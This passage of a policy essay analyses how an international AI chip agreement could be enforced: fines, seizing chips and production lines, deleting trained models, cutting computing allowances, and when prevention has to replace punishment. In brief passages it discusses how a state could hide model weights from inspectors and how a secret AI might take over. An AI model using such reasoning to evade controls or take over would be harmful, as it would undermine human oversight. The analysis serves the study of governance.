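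Defenders of a multiple can reply that it is no more severe than deterrence requires, because it is the smallest penalty that makes cheating unprofitable. They can add that $11.4 billion is not clearly out of proportion if the batch did $10 billion of expected harm, and that the maker would have known the multiple before deciding to cheat. This reply is weaker when detection is poor. With a 10 percent chance of recovery, the fine for the batch would be $40 billion even if the harm were only $1 billion. Better inspections would be fairer than such a fine.

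A multiple also makes mistakes more expensive for honest makers. An honest plant could misstate its yield by enough to account for the whole batch. The agreement could require only the profit and interest in such a case, and reserve the multiple for deliberate concealment. Cheaters would then claim an accounting error, but that would be hard to believe of a maker that had also bought 500,000 undeclared stacks of memory.

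## Removing the capability gained from the chips

The capability gained from the chips outlasts them, and fines do not remove it. Even if a court fined the maker of the 100,000 undeclared chips several times its profit, a state that had used the chips to train an AI model would still have the model.

### What remains when the chips are gone

Training an AI model uses chips to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does its task well. The finished weights are stored in a file, and running the model takes far fewer chips than training it did. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, and a fast (ten-gigabit) connection could send it abroad in about 13 minutes.

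The 100,000 chips in the example could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ training operations in a year. This assumes about 10¹⁵ operations a second for each chip, based on Scher and colleagues' estimate that 16 H100s need 7.3 days for a training run of 10²² operations. The MIRI draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, and the batch would pass this limit in less than three hours. A real project would be slower, especially if it scattered its chips among many small buildings, but even at a tenth of the speed it would pass the limit in just over a day.

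A hidden data centre can also run models that write synthetic data (text and worked solutions for training other models), test new algorithms or help engineers design better chips. Inspectors would have to deal with each differently.

| What remains | Can inspectors find it? | Can they remove it? | Can other states offset it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | At a known data centre, but hidden copies are very hard to find | Known copies only | Yes, by receiving a copy or training an equal model |
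| Synthetic data | As for weights | Known copies only | Yes, by receiving a copy |
| Research findings | Partly, through documents, code and interviews | No | Yes, if the violator publishes them |
| Better chip designs | Yes, if the violator orders the chips from a monitored factory | Not fully, but factories can refuse to make the chips | Yes, by using the same design |
| Lead over rivals | Only by comparing both sides' systems | Only indirectly | Yes, by catching up or slowing the violator down |

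Research findings are the hardest to remove because people remember them. These findings make it easier to replace what inspectors delete. Suppose a project spends 90 percent of its computing on experiments and 10 percent on the final training run. If inspectors delete the weights, the researchers can repeat the run with a tenth of the original computing because they already know which experiments failed.

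A lead in algorithms or models normally fades. According to Scher and colleagues, the computing needed for a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. A model that took 10²⁷ operations to train, or about four months' work for the batch, would need only 10²⁴ after a little over six years, and any developer could then train it within the draft's limit. But the draft would also ban the research behind these improvements, which would slow the violator's law-abiding rivals and make a lead gained by cheating last longer.

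### How far a hidden project could get

One branch of *AI 2040* follows a secret Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. In this scenario, the world has some 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and about half are used for AI research and development. The secret project therefore has about 0.5 percent as much computing power as all the open research. The forecasters expect it to progress slowly because they regard computing power as a main driver of AI research.

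How slowly the hidden project would advance is open to dispute. According to the AI Futures Project, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in the scenario without government action. One reader calculated that the hidden project would not reach superintelligence until about 2044, and asked why it would need more than ten years to do work that the open projects would have finished in about one.

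A rough calculation shows how such a long delay could arise. If research speed were proportional to computing power, a project with a two-hundredth of the computing power would need 200 years to do one year's work. It would need about 14 years if speed grew with the square root of computing power, and about six if it grew with the cube root. These rules are illustrations, not the forecasters' model, but they show how much the delay depends on how well a small project can make up for its lack of chips.

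New algorithms could speed up the secret project, which could read the research that Plan A would require AI developers to publish. A contributor to the forum discussion *Additional research for Plan A* observed that algorithms, unlike computing, spread to covert projects. The forecasters therefore want progress under Plan A to come mostly from more computing and as little as possible from new algorithms. They also expect some advances to be hard to copy, such as large collections of training exercises, software fitted to particular chips, and methods that work only at a large scale. A new model architecture, however, would spread easily. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. Another such discovery would help the secret project as much as a sevenfold increase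 in its chips. The open projects would gain equally, so the secret project would not gain on them, but it would be closer to any fixed level of dangerous capability.

Another contributor to the same discussion thought the absolute number of hidden chips was the real problem. If a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 1.5 million H100-equivalents match 1.5 million to 6 million brains. With a sufficiently efficient algorithm, that could be enough for superintelligence, even if it were a tiny share of the world's computing power. However, estimates of the brain's computing speed are very uncertain, and nobody has such an algorithm.

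The forecasters' reassuring conclusion also depends on the open projects continuing to grow. The batch of 100,000 chips is equal to 0.05 percent of a stock of 200 million, but 10 percent of a legal stock of 1 million. If governments dismantled the chip supply chain, the owner of the batch might have no serious rival. One of the forecasters accepted that a secret project of this size, which would gain little under Plan A, might then matter a lot. By 2040 it could have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times as efficient and be a few years from automating AI research.

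Supporters of dismantling the supply chain reply that most of the hidden chips would break after about five years and the project could not replace them. One supporter put the chance that spies would discover the project at over 70 percent, and expected governments serious enough to destroy their own factories to bomb it once it was found. A secret AI would also have few robots and data centres to take over, so it would have to build its own, which others would notice. These points are reasonable, but the figures are guesses. The five-year life looks too short, given that customers still rent most of the A100s on offer six years after the chip's launch.

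### Seizing the chips and the production line

If the Executive Council in the MIRI draft finds a violation, it can require the violator to give up AI hardware. The draft also treats broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, which would stop a violator from reporting hidden chips as scrap.

Seizure ends the hidden project's access to those chips, but it cannot undo the work they have already done. After three years, the batch could have performed about 9 × 10²⁷ training operations. If the production line is still running, seizure may stop the project only temporarily. A secret line that makes 25,000 chips a year, each lasting six years, can keep 150,000 in use. If inspectors took the 100,000 chips from its first four years but left the line running, it could replace them all in another four.

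Scher and colleagues give this as their reason for controlling chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips. They are particularly worried that a country could join the agreement, build up a supply chain as a member and then withdraw. They think that if the world decommissioned both its AI chips and the supply chain, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what advanced AI requires. A country that lost only a single production line and had other factories could replace it sooner. Scher and colleagues would still let monitored factories operate, because they believe inspectors can verify what the chips do and they did not want to lose the benefits of existing AI.

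Destroying production plants has a precedent. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 factories for making chemical weapons, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. But those plants made weapons that the convention banned altogether. A chip factory that hides 0.7 percent of its output as scrap also makes many lawful chips, and closing one that belonged to TSMC would hurt customers around the world. It would make more sense to put permanent inspectors in such a factory and demolish only secret lines, which make no lawful chips.

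Taking away equipment also limits what the violator can do with the knowledge it keeps. Its engineers would still know how to run the production line, but they can't make advanced chips without lithography machines, which are much harder to hide or copy than a file.

### Deleting models

The closest precedent for deleting a model comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law. In 2021 it acted against Everalbum, which had developed facial recognition with photographs from users of its Ever app. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to delete any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with those users' biometric data. The company then had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC could also demand records and interview staff, and the order was to run for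 at least 20 years.

The FTC's order against Everalbum imposed no fine but required the company to delete its models. According to Harvard's JOLT Digest, FTC Commissioner Rohit Chopra welcomed the order as a correction to earlier settlements, in which Google paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion but both kept the algorithms they had improved with improperly obtained data. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* recounts that the FTC had already made a similar demand of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. *Algorithm disgorgement*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reports that later settlements also required Amazon's camera company Ring and an education technology company to delete algorithms.

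All these cases concern improperly obtained data, not illegal chips, but the Everalbum definition would be useful for a chip agreement because the words "in whole or in part" would cover a model that a violator trained partly on declared chips and partly on hidden ones. However, if the hidden chips produced synthetic data and a hundred lawful developers unknowingly trained models on it, a literal reading would require all of them to delete those models. The agreement would have to specify how far the duty to delete extends.

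A commentary on LexBlog objected that large companies could absorb the loss and rebuild their models in days or weeks. Rebuilding that quickly depends on still having enough chips. The batch could retrain a 10²⁷-operation model in about four months, but a developer left with 1,000 chips would need more than 30 years at the same efficiency. Deletion is much more effective if inspectors seize the chips first.

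The harder problem is proving that no copy exists. A sworn statement is fairly credible in a country where prosecutors can charge a chief executive with perjury, but much less so from a government that has already concealed a data centre. Inspectors could instead try to stop a hidden copy from running, because weights are useless without chips. But a trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight would just fit in the memory of 13 H100s, and the MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. Thirteen chips could serve only a small number of users, so seizing the rest would greatly reduce, but not eliminate, what the state could do with its copy.

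Inspectors have only indirect remedies for knowledge held by people. The MIRI draft would let them interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics and track their employment. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, which governments established in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. Such a programme can discourage researchers from using what they know for another illegal project, but it depends on the cooperation of the government that employed them.

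### Less computing for the violator, more for its rivals

If inspectors cannot remove a lead, other states can try to offset it by reducing the computing that the violator may lawfully use. Suppose a state is allowed 1 million H100-equivalents and has secretly used another 100,000 for three years, a gain of 300,000 chip-years. Cutting its allowance by 10 percent for three years would remove the same amount. Deterring a state that discounts at 30 percent would require removing 4.0 times as much, the multiple given earlier. That is 1.2 million chip-years, or 40 percent of its allowance for three years.

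A cut in computing doesn't require anyone to put a price on the lead. Other countries can also enforce part of it without the violator's consent, by refusing to deliver new chips. But a cut offsets the gain only if the lawful chips would have done similar work. Under Plan A, licensed developers continue to build better models, so a cut would slow them down. Under the MIRI draft, the permitted chips would mostly run existing models, so a cut would hurt hospitals and businesses while the state kept its illegal research.

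The other way to offset a lead is to let the other states catch up. If three rivals each responded to the hidden batch by making 100,000 extra chips, they would restore the balance between the four states, but the world would be 400,000 chips above the cap instead of 100,000. That might be acceptable if the agreement is meant to preserve a balance of power, but if it exists because advanced AI is dangerous, the extra chips would add to the harm.

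The violator could instead hand its models and research to the other states. This wouldn't require new training, and the other states could check that they had received working copies much more easily than they could check that the violator had deleted all of its own. But each recipient would then have models that the agreement was supposed to prevent, and thieves could steal them from more places.

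### Restoration, punishment and the law between states

Arms-control analysts discussed the weakness of catching up as a deterrent more than sixty years ago. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, considered four consequences for a state caught cheating: hostile world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further. He developed the argument in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", asking what the injured states would do once they discovered a violation, since a cheater who expects to avoid or absorb their response has little reason to fear discovery.

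Iklé thought that the prospect of restoration would deter few violators. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, quotes his summary of the cheater's position: "heads you lose, tails we're even". The cheater gains a lead if the violation goes undetected, and ends up no worse off than its rivals if it is found. Disgorgement of profits has the same flaw. Iklé therefore favoured punitive measures that would leave the violator worse off than if it had complied, such as a large increase in the injured states' military spending. He accepted that those states would have to pay for the increase and risk an arms race.

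For AI, a punitive race would be even harder to justify. Extra weapons might make an injured state safer, but Scher and colleagues believe that any state's superintelligence could kill everyone, including that state's own citizens. States that share this belief would need to punish the violator in other ways, such as trade sanctions or cuts to its computing.

Under general international law, a state that breaks an obligation must stop and make full reparation. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out these rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Reparation starts with restitution, which means restoring the situation that existed before the wrongful act, unless that is impossible or the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit. A state could hand over chips and delete files, but it could not make its researchers forget what they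 had learned. It would owe compensation for financial damage that restitution did not repair, but the general rules do not provide for punitive damages. States may agree on special rules of their own, so they could charge a violator a multiple of its gain, but they would have to write that penalty into their agreement.

An injured state may also take countermeasures, which means temporarily breaking one of its own obligations to the violator to make it comply. A countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible, and it must end when the violator has met its obligations. It may not involve force, which rules out bombing a data centre. Suspending chip deliveries would probably qualify. The International Court of Justice applied the proportionality test in 1997, in a case about the Danube. Czechoslovakia had diverted most of the river for its own use after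 Hungary abandoned a joint dam project. The court ruled that this was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource. A state that lost nearly all its permitted computing to countermeasures could make a similar argument.

Treaty law provides a clearer basis for catching up. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious breach by one party can allow any other party to suspend its own obligations, if such a breach radically changes every party's position under that type of treaty. A binding limit on AI chips could well be such a treaty. Other parties could then lawfully exceed the cap too, which would undermine it, so the drafters might prefer to restrict this right and specify a different remedy in advance.

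### Whether a decisive lead is worth any fine

The main argument for penalties aimed at capability is that a state may accept any fine in return for a decisive lead. Let W be the value it places on such a lead and s the chance that its project succeeds before anyone shuts it down. If the project succeeds, the state is too powerful to punish. If it fails, the state pays a fine F. Ignoring discounting and the cost of the project, cheating stops paying when

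F ≥ W × s / (1 − s).

The chance of success depends on how long the project needs. Suppose it requires T years of work, inspectors find it at a constant rate λ, and other states need a further L years to stop it. The project succeeds if nobody discovers it in its first T − L years, so

s = e^(−λ(T − L)).

If T is shorter than L, the project always succeeds. The table shows the chance of success for two inspection systems and two speeds of response.

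| Detection rate λ | Time from discovery to shutdown (L) | Project needs 3 years | Project needs 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 years | 78% | 14% |
| 0.25 | 1 month | 48% | 8% |
| 2.7 | 2 years | 7% | Almost zero |
| 2.7 | 1 month | 0.04% | Almost zero |

Suppose a government values a decisive lead at $5 trillion (an invented figure) and needs three years to achieve it. With slow detection and a slow response, the fine would have to be about $18 trillion to deter it, which no state could pay. Fast detection alone reduces the required fine to $360 billion, and fast detection followed by a shutdown within a month reduces it to about $2 billion. If the government places unlimited value on the lead, no finite fine is enough in any row of the table.

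Governments may not value a lead that highly. Scher and colleagues call a race to superintelligence "lose-lose", and a government that agreed would see its own secret project as a threat. But fear of AI doesn't remove all temptation to cheat. Two governments that think AI is very dangerous may agree on a lower cap, and each could still gain an advantage by slightly exceeding it. A state may also want a modest military advantage that carries little risk of catastrophe. W is then smaller, and an ordinary penalty is more likely to deter the state.

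Penalties aimed at capability may also be hard to enforce, because inspectors might have to search military and intelligence computers for a one-terabyte file of model weights, which few governments would allow. The MIRI draft permits challenge inspections of suspected sites, but limits them to 20 a year in each country and gives the host 24 hours to grant access. During that time, others may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, but the host could still send the weights elsewhere over a network. If inspectors insisted on a wider search, the country might leave the agreement and end their access to its factories. Leaving one copy of an old model undiscovered could be less dangerous than losing the ability to detect the next batch of chips.

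A threat of severe punishment can also be hard to believe. Iklé expected injured states to hesitate if punishing a violation would endanger more promising long-term policies, and he noted that the public worldwide forgets quickly. Roberts adds that countries act slowly when a violation does not threaten them directly. For example, Middle Eastern states did little about North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states did little about Iraq's weapons. Many allies also doubted American evidence after the US government failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its partners had used chemical and biological weapons in Asia.

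Sanctions have sometimes worked. According to Roberts, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci said they played an important part in North Korea's decision to accept a nuclear deal in the 1990s. North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The threats in the MIRI draft are less believable against the United States and China, the Executive Council's first members. The council would need consensus for challenge inspections and other decisions, so either country could block action against itself unless the final text excluded the accused state from the vote. Both also have a veto in the UN Security Council.

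### When prevention must replace punishment

Punishment can work if the violator is still within reach when the penalty comes and the penalty outweighs the gains the violator keeps. Both conditions usually hold for a chipmaker that sells its undeclared chips for money. They do not both hold for a state that may build a decisive AI system in the time needed to discover and stop it, so other governments have to stop that state before it finishes the system.

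Scher and colleagues argue that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous model. At present, inspectors would mainly need to prevent large training runs. Once a model exists that can do catastrophic harm simply by being run, inspectors would also have to control what every large enough group of chips was running, which requires much more intrusive monitoring.

For covert overproduction, prevention means stopping the chips before they reach a data centre. This is another reason to let inspectors hold suspicious shipments on their own authority. Even a well-designed penalty comes too late if the hidden project can finish before the council votes.

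Declared chips are easier to stop because other states could disable them at the monitored sites in MIRI's draft. The draft also allows for chips that inspectors can switch off remotely, and Plan A contains a comparable deterrent, "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". None of these measures would work on chips from a secret factory, which could leave out the remote switch.

Prevention has to rely on suspicion more often than punishment does, so it will sometimes target innocent parties. A government that was wrong can release a shipment or switch a data centre back on, but it can't undo an air strike, and a strike on a nuclear-armed state could start a war worse than the violation. The agreement should therefore let inspectors take reversible steps quickly and require much stronger evidence before anyone destroys equipment. If a project could finish before the evidence was complete, governments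 would have to choose between acting on suspicion and risking that the project succeeds.
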